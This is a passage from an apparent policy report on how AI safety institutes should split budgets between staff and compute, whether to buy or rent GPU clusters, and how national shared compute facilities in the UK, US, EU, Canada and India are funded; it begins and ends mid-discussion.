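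Newer work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in estimates of a related quantity, the return on extra research effort. Those estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better ideas and more machines.

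An experiment would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, perhaps replacing some of the people with AI agents to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But their answers would have to be precise, because in the example above, doubling the researchers alone would raise output by 33% if s were 0.5 and by 46% if s were 2. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish these cases much better, since output would be 1.8 times as high in the first and 4.3 times as high in the second, but few managers have any experience to base an answer on.

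### How AI companies split their costs

Companies' accounts show how they divide money between staff and computing, but not whether that split is a good one. These figures from Epoch AI compare research compute with staff costs at three companies.

| Company and period | Research compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 75% |
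| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | At most 2,900 | At least 59% |

The staff figures cover the whole company, including sales and administration, so compute's share of research costs alone is higher. (Anthropic's $2,900 million also includes other expenses.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data in which labour makes up around 70% of research and development spending in general. The two Chinese companies nearly reverse that proportion.

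Anthropic's spending has since shifted further towards computing. Its employees cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that spending served customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used the company's registration statement to calculate that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on research, model development, internal use and free users. At the same share, those uses would have cost about $7.3 billion in the third quarter, more than four times the cost of all its employees.

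Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense almost quadrupled, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This growth doesn't prove that compute is replacing researchers, because larger experiments can raise compute's share of spending even if no machine replaces anyone. Suppose the price of computing halves while a useful experiment comes to need four times as much of it. Each experiment then costs twice as much. Even if s is zero and each researcher still needs the same number of experiments, a company that began by spending equally on staff and compute would have to devote 67% of its budget to compute.

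If a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, each input's share of spending also measures how much a small increase in that input would raise output. A compute share of 75% would mean that 1% more compute raises research output by about 0.75%, and 1% more staff raises it by about 0.25%. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the company has not found the best mix, its shares still reflect what its managers believe about each input's contribution. A public institute's budget shares reveal much less, because budget rules and hiring limits may have determined them.

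A public institute also pays less for staff than an AI company does. According to Kabir, Anthropic's average employee cost $106,920 a month, or $1.28 million a year, probably including a lot of stock. That is seven to eight times the estimated full cost of an AISI researcher. Suppose a company spends 81% of its research money on compute, and an institute with the same production function pays the same for GPUs but 7.6 times less for equally good researchers. By the formula, the institute's best compute share is 36% if s is 2 and 92% if s is 0.5, so copying the company's split would be a mistake in both cases.

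Staff and computing contribute differently to research at AI companies and public institutes. A company training frontier models uses most of its research compute to try out ideas, whereas an institute that tests finished models needs few such trials. The institute's main task is to design tests that people can trust and interpret the results. Designing a test can cost far more than running it, as with AISI's hardest simulated network. A company can also recover its compute spending from customers if the research improves its product, but an institute's budget doesn't automatically grow when it finds a dangerous flaw.

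Some institute work, such as training models for experiments, resembles a company's. For an institute that mostly tests models, the 70% labour share for research in general is probably a better starting point than the AI companies' shares, which are better for a laboratory that mostly trains models.

### When compute buys labour

The simple model treats compute as machine time for experiments. AI agents can also write code, run those experiments and analyse the results, so compute now buys some labour as well. Whitfill and Wu represent an agent that can do everything a researcher does by adding it to the workforce:

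labour = people + effective computing for agents ÷ computing needed per agent.

Better algorithms increase each chip's effective computing, so the same chips can run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues separate three inputs: human labour, compute for experiments and compute for agents. This division is more useful for an institute's budget than a single line for compute, because agents can partly replace researchers, while compute for experiments is something researchers need to do their work.

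OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That means the share must have started below 1%, but OpenAI did not say what it had reached.

The effect of this extra labour again depends on s. Suppose an institute spends equally on staff and experiments, and agents then make every researcher four times as productive while the compute for experiments stays the same. The institute's output would rise to 1.6 times its old level if s is 0.5, or 2.25 times if s is 2. If s is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of free researchers could only double output, because they would have to wait for experiments to run.

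The best split would also change, because labour would cost a quarter as much for the same work. Leaving out the cost of running the agents, the share of the budget for experiments should rise to 67% if s is 0.5 and fall to 20% if s is 2. But if s is 2, some of the labour budget would pay for agents, which run on compute. Total spending on compute could therefore rise in either case, mainly for experiments if s is 0.5 and for agents if s is 2.

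### How much direction agents still need

Most of the 2026 evidence on agents in research comes from AI companies, and much of it measures something other than the need for supervision. Cunningham and colleagues brought together the main results:

- Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4 when using Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.
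- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more research.
- In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
- Leading models usually did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems.
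- In a study of four attempts at autonomous research, agents had weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

The results on research decisions matter most for staffing because they concern judgement, which people often expect to remain a human task. The model did no better than a person in about a third of decisions, and someone still has to recognise those cases. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and other recent models, so agents probably need less direction now.

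These results don't show how many hours people spend directing and checking each project, which is the figure a manager most needs. The following example shows why this matters. A project takes 100 hours without agents, and a researcher costs $125 an hour ($200,000 a year for 1,600 hours of work). Agents can do part of the project for $10 per hour of human work they replace. Staff hours include all time spent instructing and checking the agents.

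| Case | Staff hours | Staff cost | Agent cost | Total | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | $12,500 | $0 | $12,500 | 0% |
| Agents replace 70 hours | 30 | $3,750 | $700 | $4,450 | 16% |
| Same, at half the agent price | 30 | $3,750 | $350 | $4,100 | 9% |
| Same, at ten times the agent price | 30 | $3,750 | $7,000 | $10,750 | 65% |
| Agents replace 85 hours | 15 | $1,875 | $850 | $2,725 | 31% |
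| Agents replace only 40 hours | 60 | $7,500 | $400 | $7,900 | 5% |

Halving the price of agents cuts the cost of the main case by 8%, while halving the time people must spend cuts it by 39%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction between technical progress that gets more AI research from each unit of compute and progress that shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do. On the figures above, an institute would gain much more from the second kind.

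### Should institutes move money from staff to compute?

Institutes have a strong case for moving money from staff to computing wherever agents can already do the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that compute's share of research spending will rise as AI takes over tasks from people, and proposes tracking that share as a measure of automation. In the example, using agents raises the share from zero to 16% and cuts the project's total cost by almost two-thirds, so an institute that kept paying people for all 100 hours would be wasting public money.

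But the example doesn't justify an equally large cut in staff, because an institute with a fixed budget could spend the savings on more projects, each of which would also need 30 hours of human time. With $1 million, it could complete 80 projects without agents, using 8,000 staff hours, or about 225 projects with them, using about 6,700. Its staff budget would fall by only 16% while its output almost tripled. A larger cut would make sense only if the institute had no other useful projects to do, or if agents were so expensive that they took up much more of the budget.

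The same example supports the idea that expert judgement becomes more valuable. In the main case, one hour of a researcher's time and $23 worth of agents produce work that used to take 3.3 hours. If that work is still worth $125 for each of those hours, the researcher's hour now contributes

3.33 × $125 − $23 = $393,

more than three times what it costs. If agents replace 85 hours instead of 70, the figure rises to $777. An institute in that position should be willing to pay considerably more for someone who can design a sound test or notice a misleading result, even while it spends more on compute.

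That conclusion has limits too. The extra projects may be less useful than the first ones, which would lower the value of each expert hour. If ministers want a fixed number of reports and each report takes half as many expert hours, an institute will need fewer experts, however valuable each hour is. Models are also getting better at research decisions, so some judgement that is scarce this year may soon be plentiful.

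A safety institute has more reason than most laboratories to have people make the final judgements. If it used a company's model to design, run and interpret a test of that company's next model, a flaw shared by both models could affect every step. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk, but the institute would still need staff who could decide which results to trust when the models' results differed. That takes experience, which many of these staff gained from routine work that agents now do. An institute that stops hiring junior researchers may save money for a few years and then have nobody ready to replace its experts.

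An institute can find out how far to shift its budget by recording how long staff spend directing and checking agents on a sample of projects. If that time fell from 30 hours per project to 15, the same staff could handle twice as many projects, and buying more agent time would make sense. If it stayed at 30 and everyone was already busy, extra agents would only produce results that nobody had time to check.

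## Is it cheaper to buy a cluster or to rent one?

Buying is cheaper for an institute that will keep its accelerators busy for most of their life, and renting is cheaper for one that needs them in bursts. The break-even utilisation depends heavily on the rental price. For Nvidia's H100, an older but still common accelerator, it was about 72% over four years at the prices specialist rental companies charged in October 2026, but only 29% at Amazon's list price.

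### What an owner pays for

The total cost of ownership is everything an owner spends on a machine over its life. Accelerators come in servers, usually eight to a server, with ordinary processors and memory. The servers also need a fast network, data storage, a building, electricity, cooling, repairs and people to operate them.

Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt data center, the giant kind that AI companies use, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Such a site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Bernstein figures in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* put electrical and mechanical equipment, such as transformers and cooling, at almost a third of spending and storage at 1% to 1.5%.

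A public institute buys on a much smaller scale, and its staff costs matter more. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of the cost of running AI models, uses assumptions that suit a small buyer. Its eight-accelerator server costs $285,000 and is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, like Nvidia's H100 server. The table converts these figures into costs per accelerator, with two added assumptions: the server draws 70% of its rated power on average, and two engineers costing $200,000 each look after 256 accelerators.

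| Cost per accelerator | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Server, including chips | $285,000 ÷ 8 | $35,625 once |
| Network and storage | 18% of the server price | $6,413 once |
| Building and cooling | Hosting at $150 per kilowatt a month | $2,525 a year |
| Repairs and other operations | 3.5% of the purchase cost | $1,471 a year |
| Electricity | 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1,290 a year |
| Operators | Two engineers for 256 accelerators | $1,563 a year |

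The purchase cost is therefore about $42,040 per accelerator and the running cost about $6,850 a year.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an accelerator costs P to buy, lasts n years and costs O a year to run. Its owner pays P/n + O a year, however much anyone uses it. Someone who rents at c dollars an hour and uses the accelerator for a share u of the year's 8,760 hours pays 8,760 × u × c. The two costs are equal at

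u* = (P/n + O) ÷ (8,760 × c).

With P = $40,000, n = 4, O = $6,000 and c = $3, this gives

u* = ($10,000 + $6,000) ÷ $26,280 = 61%.

An institute that would use the accelerator for more than about 5,330 hours a year, or 103 hours a week, saves money by buying.

The formula leaves out interest and resale value. It also assumes that the rent stays the same for n years and that the renter pays only for the hours it uses, both of which can be far from true.

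### The answer at 2026 prices

The price of renting an H100 varies widely between suppliers. In mid-October, actual rentals from specialist companies averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon's list price in July was $55.04 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $6.88 per H100 (*Joules-to-GDP*, 2026). The lowest specialist price that *AquiLLM* (2026) found in September was about $2. The computing bills calculated earlier at $2 an hour would be 37% higher at $2.74.

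This table gives the break-even utilisation for the costs above.

| Chip life | Rent of $2.00 | $2.74 | $3.53 | $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 119% | 87% | 67% | 35% |
| 4 years | 99% | 72% | 56% | 29% |
| 5 years | 87% | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| 6 years | 79% | 58% | 45% | 23% |

A break-even point above 100% means that renting is cheaper even if the machine runs constantly. A fourth year of useful life lowers the break-even point by 15 percentage points at $2.74, but the choice of supplier has a larger effect. An institute that compares a purchase only with Amazon's list price will nearly always conclude that it should buy.

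Interest makes buying slightly less attractive. A rate of 4% a year would add about $1,070 a year to the cost of each accelerator over four years and raise the break-even point at $2.74 from 72% to 77%.

### Newer chips and unstable rents

The case for buying looks much stronger for Nvidia's newer B300. An eight-chip B300 server cost about $550,000 in the US in April, as Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported. Network and storage at the same 18% bring this to $81,125 per accelerator. Running costs would be about $9,600 a year if the server draws 14 kilowatts. By late November the B300's implied rent was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Over four years, the break-even point is

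($20,281 + $9,600) ÷ (8,760 × $10.85) = 31%.

At that rent, a fully used server would earn back its purchase price in about nine months. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same payback time for the B200, a slightly older chip.

That rent probably won't last four years. On one price index, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz, and CFi.CN reports that it had reached $8.92 by early December. Rents this volatile can also fall quickly. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes SpaceX cutting its rents for chips of this generation from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

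If the B300's rent started at $10.85 and halved every year, it would average $5.09 over four years, and the break-even point would rise from 31% to 67%. Halving every year is a harsh assumption, but the H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. An institute that bought H100s in 2023 because renting was expensive would have saved much less than it expected.

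### Ways of renting

Providers sell accelerator time on very different terms:

- On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. They pay for this flexibility, and there may be nothing left to rent. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.
- Spot customers use spare capacity at discounts of up to about 90%, but the provider can take the machine back at any moment. This suits short, independent jobs better than a long training run.
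- Reserved capacity guarantees accelerators for a fixed period, from days to several years. For terms of three months or more, providers typically want 25% in advance, which can be awkward for public bodies whose finance rules discourage prepayment.
- Dedicated machines serve one customer only. AI companies often rent whole clusters this way for four or five years and influence their design, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

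Reserving a server in advance used to be much cheaper than renting one on demand. In late 2025, Amazon charged $31.46 an hour for a reserved server with eight H100s, 43% below its lowest on-demand price (Sochat and Milroy, 2025, *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models*). By October 2026 it charged $47.76, and the discount had shrunk to 13%, according to the updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some customers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure future capacity.

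A customer who reserves a machine pays for idle hours too, so the break-even formula doesn't apply. The better comparison is between the contract price and the owner's cost for every hour of the year, busy or idle. On the H100 figures above, ownership costs $1.98 an hour over four years and $2.38 over three. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. An institute that needs the machines all the time would probably save money by buying if they stayed useful for four years, but could easily lose money if they lasted only three.

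### What published comparisons found

Universities have long reported that their own clusters cost much less than the cloud. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, cite a 2018 study that found outsourcing a university's computing would have cost three times as much as running its own supercomputer. They write that the general conclusion still holds. The ratio is out of date, however, because it predates the H100 and the specialist companies that now rent out accelerators for less than half of Amazon's list price. Most of these researchers work at centers that run such machines, so they have an interest in the result.

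More recently, the University of Florida (2026) estimated that machines on campus cost one-third to one-half as much as the equivalent cloud service when demand is constant. The H100 figures are roughly consistent with this. An owner's cost of $1.98 an hour is 29% of Amazon's list price and 56% of the median advertised price, but 72% of what customers of specialist companies actually paid.

The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* prices the use of the university's cluster at cloud rental rates, but warns readers not to treat the result as a saving. Anyone renting that much computing in the cloud would negotiate discounts or reorganise the work. The estimate also leaves out what the university spends on staff, buildings and power.

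An institute can sometimes save more by choosing a cheaper chip than by choosing between buying and renting. Afzal (2026) used *Wattlytics*, a German computing center's tool for comparing the lifetime costs of clusters, and found that energy-efficient chips were sometimes more cost-effective overall than faster ones. The comparison covered scientific simulations such as molecular modelling, so an AI institute would need to run its own.

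### Costs outside the price

Demand for computing comes in bursts, and an institute may want capacity at the same time as everyone else. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This correlation doesn't prove that the releases caused the jumps, and it matters mainly for tests of models that an institute downloads. Still, an institute that rents only when it needs to can end up with half as much computing as it budgeted for.

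An institute that can afford to rent machines may still not get them. Customers often have to ask the provider for a quota, and a quota doesn't guarantee that the machines are available. Sochat and Milroy describe a study in which researchers paid $4,000 for part of a cluster while they waited for the remaining machines, which never came. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) reports that its accelerator experiments could not run at all on one of Amazon's services. An institute that owns its cluster always has its machines, but it can't expand from, for example, 64 accelerators to 200 for an urgent week.

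Buying takes longer than renting. By April 2026, customers had already booked all the new rental capacity due to open before August or September, and delivery times for new servers were growing. Nvidia has told its largest customers that many servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). A 15% increase would add $3.1 million to the April price of a cluster of 256 B300s, which was $20.8 million. If the institute had to rent the same machines while it waited, six months of full use would cost another $12.2 million at $10.85 per GPU per hour.

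The useful life of the chips is hard to predict. Old chips eventually lose almost all their value. A second-hand V100, a leading chip of the late 2010s, cost about $200 in 2024 and between $50 and $60 by March 2026 (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026). But the fall can be slow. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at prices agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked three generations of chips from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rent fell by 40% for the oldest generation but rose by 19% for the middle one, which includes the H100.

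Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A public institute can't reduce the risk of a short lifespan by buying a little of the newest hardware each year if suppliers sell it only in large units. A rack of 72 next-generation Nvidia accelerators may cost up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. That is nearly the whole yearly budget of the US testing center.

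Cloud companies often charge customers to move data out, but these charges are a smaller problem for most AI work than for other science. Sochat and Milroy cite estimates that the price is 3.5 to 80 times the underlying cost, and the University of Chicago says these charges dominate real cloud bills for research. But at an illustrative 9 cents per gigabyte, moving one terabyte of model weights would cost $90. Moving a petabyte of recorded model activity would cost $90,000, so an institute should analyse such data where it is stored.

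A rented machine is in someone else's building, which matters for sensitive tests. On a shared service, other customers' jobs may run on the same server, separated only by software. A dedicated machine isn't shared with other customers, but the provider's staff still control the premises and much of the maintenance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who use AI models, warns that cloud companies may use uploaded data to improve their services or train AI, although customers can opt out. Renting also leaves most of the legal duties with the customer, who remains responsible for about two-thirds of the regulatory controls by the University of Florida's estimate.

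These risks are acceptable for ordinary experiments on public models, but much harder to accept for test questions about chemical weapons or for weights that a developer has lent with the safeguards removed. An institute could keep that sensitive work on a small machine of its own and rent computing for everything else, provided it has someone to keep the machine's security up to date.

Renting also makes an institute dependent on its supplier's prices and contract terms. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). CoreWeave, another provider, reportedly raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three (gmays, *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*).

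### Two institutes

An institute might test downloadable models in four campaigns a year, each using 64 H100s for three weeks. If it bought the machines, they would be in use for 2,016 hours a year, or 23% of the time. It would need two engineers even for this small cluster, because with only one, nobody could run it when that engineer was on holiday or had resigned.

| 64 H100s, 23% utilisation | Cost per year |
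|---|---|
| Buy, four-year life | $1.41 million |
| Rent at $3.53 an hour | $0.46 million |
| Rent at Amazon's $6.88 | $0.89 million |

Renting is clearly cheaper. Even if the two engineers cost nothing, owning would cost $1.01 million. The main risk of renting is that no machines will be available when a campaign has to start. The institute could reserve 16 accelerators all year at $2.40 an hour and rent the other 48 for each campaign, for a total of $0.68 million. This is $220,000 more than renting all of them only for campaigns, but it would guarantee some capacity at all times and let staff develop tests between campaigns.

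If the campaigns only run models, without studying their internals or retraining them, the institute may not need to rent accelerators. It could instead pay by the token to use a downloadable model on another company's servers. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 while accelerator rents rose. Low token prices may not last if the companies selling tokens are losing money.

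Now consider an institute that trains models for experiments all year and keeps 256 H100s busy 85% of the time.

| 256 H100s, 85% utilisation | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Buy, four-year life | $4.4 million |
| Buy, three-year life | $5.3 million |
| Rent by the hour at $2.74 | $5.2 million |
| One-year contracts at $2.40 | $5.4 million |
| Rent by the hour at Amazon's $6.88 | $13.1 million |

Buying saves $0.8 million to $0.9 million a year compared with renting from specialist companies if the chips last four years, or $0.5 million to $0.7 million after interest at 4%. If they last only three years, the saving almost disappears. Buying also requires $10.8 million at the start, which is easier to obtain under some budget rules than others. The institute should buy if it is confident that its experiments will continue for four years and that it can keep the engineers. A saving of less than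 a fifth is a poor reason to buy if the research plan could change after two years.

Many institutes have both steady work and bursts, and can buy computing for the steady work and rent it for the bursts. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford blueprint for a US national research cloud, recommended investing in both public machines and commercial services, with the commercial cloud as the quick way to start, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021).

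### Is independence worth paying for?

Supporters of ownership argue that a public institute should not depend on companies it may have to criticise. Google develops leading AI models and rents out accelerators, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers. An institute that tests a company's model on the same company's cloud gives that company some power over the work's price, timing and perhaps privacy. An institute that owns its cluster can run a test for as long as it likes, without the risk that a supplier will end its contract.

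A small institute may be unable to use that independence. If one of its two engineers leaves, the other has to handle every failed disk, security update and user request, and public-sector pay makes it slow to find a replacement. Snapp-Childs and colleagues, who generally favour ownership, accept that an institution too small to hire and keep such staff can reasonably rely on desktop computers and the cloud. They also warn that outsourcing can hide costs, because researchers without training end up doing the support work. An institute that rents therefore still needs some engineering time, though not usually a team that can repair hardware.

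The cost of the two engineers also sets a minimum size for a worthwhile purchase. Without them, each H100 costs its owner about $15,800 a year over four years. Renting one for 85% of the year at $2.74 an hour costs $20,400. The difference is about $4,600, so the cluster needs

$400,000 ÷ $4,600 = 87 accelerators

before buying saves anything. Against Amazon's list price, 12 accelerators would be enough.

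An institute that owns its cluster still depends on the chipmaker for software and spare parts. An institute with steady work for fewer than about 90 accelerators could get much of the protection that ownership gives by renting from two companies that don't develop AI models and regularly checking that its software runs on both.

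## How do shared national facilities work, and who pays to run them?

Instead of buying or renting a cluster, an institute can use a shared national facility. The government usually pays for the machine, a university or research center runs it, and users get time free or at a reduced price. Governments publish purchase budgets far more often than running costs. The UK, for example, has announced a £750 million AI computer without saying how much it will spend to run it. A safety institute must also consider delays and security, because most facilities require researchers to apply for time well in advance.

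### From purchase to a running job

The funder chooses a host with enough space, electricity and cooling, and either the funder or the host buys the machine. The host employs the engineers who keep the machine working and the support staff who help users adapt their software to it.

Isambard-AI's 5,448 accelerators could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 43 million if repairs and upgrades take up a tenth of the time. The funder divides these hours among groups of users, who apply for them. Reviewers then award each successful project a number of GPU-hours to use by a certain date.

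The project's researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that sets the order in which jobs run. The scheduler starts a job when enough accelerators are free and deducts the hours it uses from the project's award. An award therefore lets a project join the queue but doesn't guarantee when its jobs will start.

Some users also get a quota, either as a number of GPU-hours or as a set of reserved accelerators. Suppose an institute gets a tenth of Isambard-AI. With a quota of hours, it gets 4.8 million GPU-hours a year and could use 2,000 accelerators for 100 days, but it has to wait for them to become free. With a reservation, it gets about 545 accelerators that nobody else can use. Its jobs start at once, but it can't run any that need more accelerators than that, and it loses any hours it doesn't use.

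### The UK AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two computers, Isambard-AI and the smaller Dawn at Cambridge. Dawn has about 1,024 Intel accelerators, according to a parliamentary answer by the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government's partners bought the hardware. In a later answer, Narayan said the department had no central record of when they bought the chips, which probably makes it harder to plan their replacement.

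DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. Over £1 billion was to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Up to £750 million was for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. AIRR's twentyfold increase is in speed, and newer chips do more work per hour, so the number of GPU-hours will grow by much less.

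The roadmap divides AIRR's time among three groups. Universities, companies and public bodies can apply for short projects, and larger scientific programmes can apply through themed calls. Two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit (which backs British AI companies), have guaranteed access and decide for themselves how to use it. The roadmap doesn't give the size of either share, so AISI's could be a few hundred accelerators or a few thousand.

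Demand is far greater than supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most

(5,448 + 1,024) × 8,760 = 56.7 million GPU-hours a year,

even if they never stopped and had no other users. The requests probably overstate what the start-ups need, since the time is free and some projects may last longer than a year. At $2 an hour they were worth $134 million, or about $670,000 per application, and few young companies would have spent that much of their own money. The Sovereign AI Unit doubled the start-ups' allocation in June 2026 without giving its size. Until new machines open, a bigger allocation for start-ups leaves less for everyone without a guarantee.

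### Rented capacity and new machines

AIRR's expansion will include some rented computing. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, describes a cloud contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years. The contract would provide a fixed amount of capacity, with more on demand. According to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a single supplier would rent computing from several cloud companies, connect it to AIRR and support users. DSIT was still consulting possible suppliers in February 2026 and described the service as a future addition in July, so it had probably spent little or nothing on the contract by then.

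Most of the money is for new machines. In June 2026 the government announced another AIRR computer, separate from the one in Edinburgh, with a build budget of £750 million. DSIT planned to spend £150 million on new types of chip for running finished models, £250 million on more specialised hardware, and £350 million on established hardware, the data center and its infrastructure. The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in 2029-30. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) also lists £36 million for upgrading Dawn.

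| Part of the AIRR expansion | Planned amount (£ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New computer and its data center | 750 | 72% |
| Rented cloud capacity | Up to 250 | 24% |
| Upgrade at Cambridge | 36 | 3% |
| Total | Up to 1,036 | |

The total is close to the roadmap's "over £1 billion", so these are probably the main parts of the expansion. If so, rented capacity makes up at most a quarter of the expansion, or an eighth of the whole £2 billion.

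The cloud contract will pay for less computing than £250 million would buy. Another notice on Find a Tender lists it at £214.4 million without value-added tax. If the supplier charged nothing for its own work, that would rent about 3,000 H100s for four years at $2.74 per GPU-hour and $1.33 to the pound, or about 750 of the newer B300s at their November 2026 price of $10.85.

### The US separates the service from the machines

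The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that belong to federal agencies, universities and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

The operations center that NSF launched in September 2026 will turn the pilot into a permanent service. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF wants the operations center to run a national website for users, coordinate the organizations that supply computing, and train and support researchers.

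NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) says the center's award will not include money to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or to run competitions for choosing them. The award's $7 million a year would cover about 28 people at an assumed full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for software or travel. The cost of the accelerators is spread across the budgets of agencies and private partners, so the total cost of NAIRR is hard to work out.

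The Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which serves all sciences, will be one of the largest federal machines for academic users. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts the project's total cost at $457 million and requests $201 million of that for 2026. NSF's *FY 2024 Budget Request to Congress* (2023) estimated the total at $520 million to $620 million, depending on how the project obtained its data center. Leasing a data center instead of building one lowers the construction cost but adds rent to every later budget. The $201 million would come from an account for building major facilities, so NSF has to fund the running costs from elsewhere.

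In July 2025 a House committee recommended $25 million for the NAIRR pilot in 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, would establish NAIRR in law. Like the pilot, this version of NAIRR would rely on computing that agencies, states and private organisations contribute.

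### Europe, Canada and India

The EU shares the cost of its supercomputers with the countries that host them, through a partnership called EuroHPC. For its most powerful machines, the EU can pay up to half of both the purchase and the running costs, and its share of the computing time depends on its contribution. The host country, sometimes with partners, pays the rest and allocates the remaining time.

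JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has one of the clearer published budgets. It costs about €500 million to buy and run for around six years. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. The contract for the machine, including maintenance, was worth €273 million, or 55% of the total. The other 45% covers costs such as the building, electricity and staff.

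EuroHPC had also chosen 19 AI Factories by October 2025. An AI Factory combines an AI computer with training and technical support, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. These companies can get free computing time for research and innovation. Small amounts require a short application, and large amounts require a fuller review. The UK belongs to EuroHPC, so British researchers can use some of these machines.

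In 2024, Canada's government announced a plan to spend up to C$2 billion on computing for AI. The plan includes up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The last fund covers up to two-thirds of a company's bill from a Canadian cloud service, or half if the service is foreign. At the two-thirds rate, C$300 million would support C$450 million of computing.

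India subsidises users instead of buying a large national machine for them. Private companies own the accelerators and offer them at prices agreed with the government, which pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 accelerators at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour, or roughly $0.70. If the subsidy is 40%, the full price is ₹108 and the government pays ₹43. The compute programme's budget of about ₹45.6 billion would then subsidise

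₹45.6 billion ÷ ₹43 = 1.06 billion GPU-hours,

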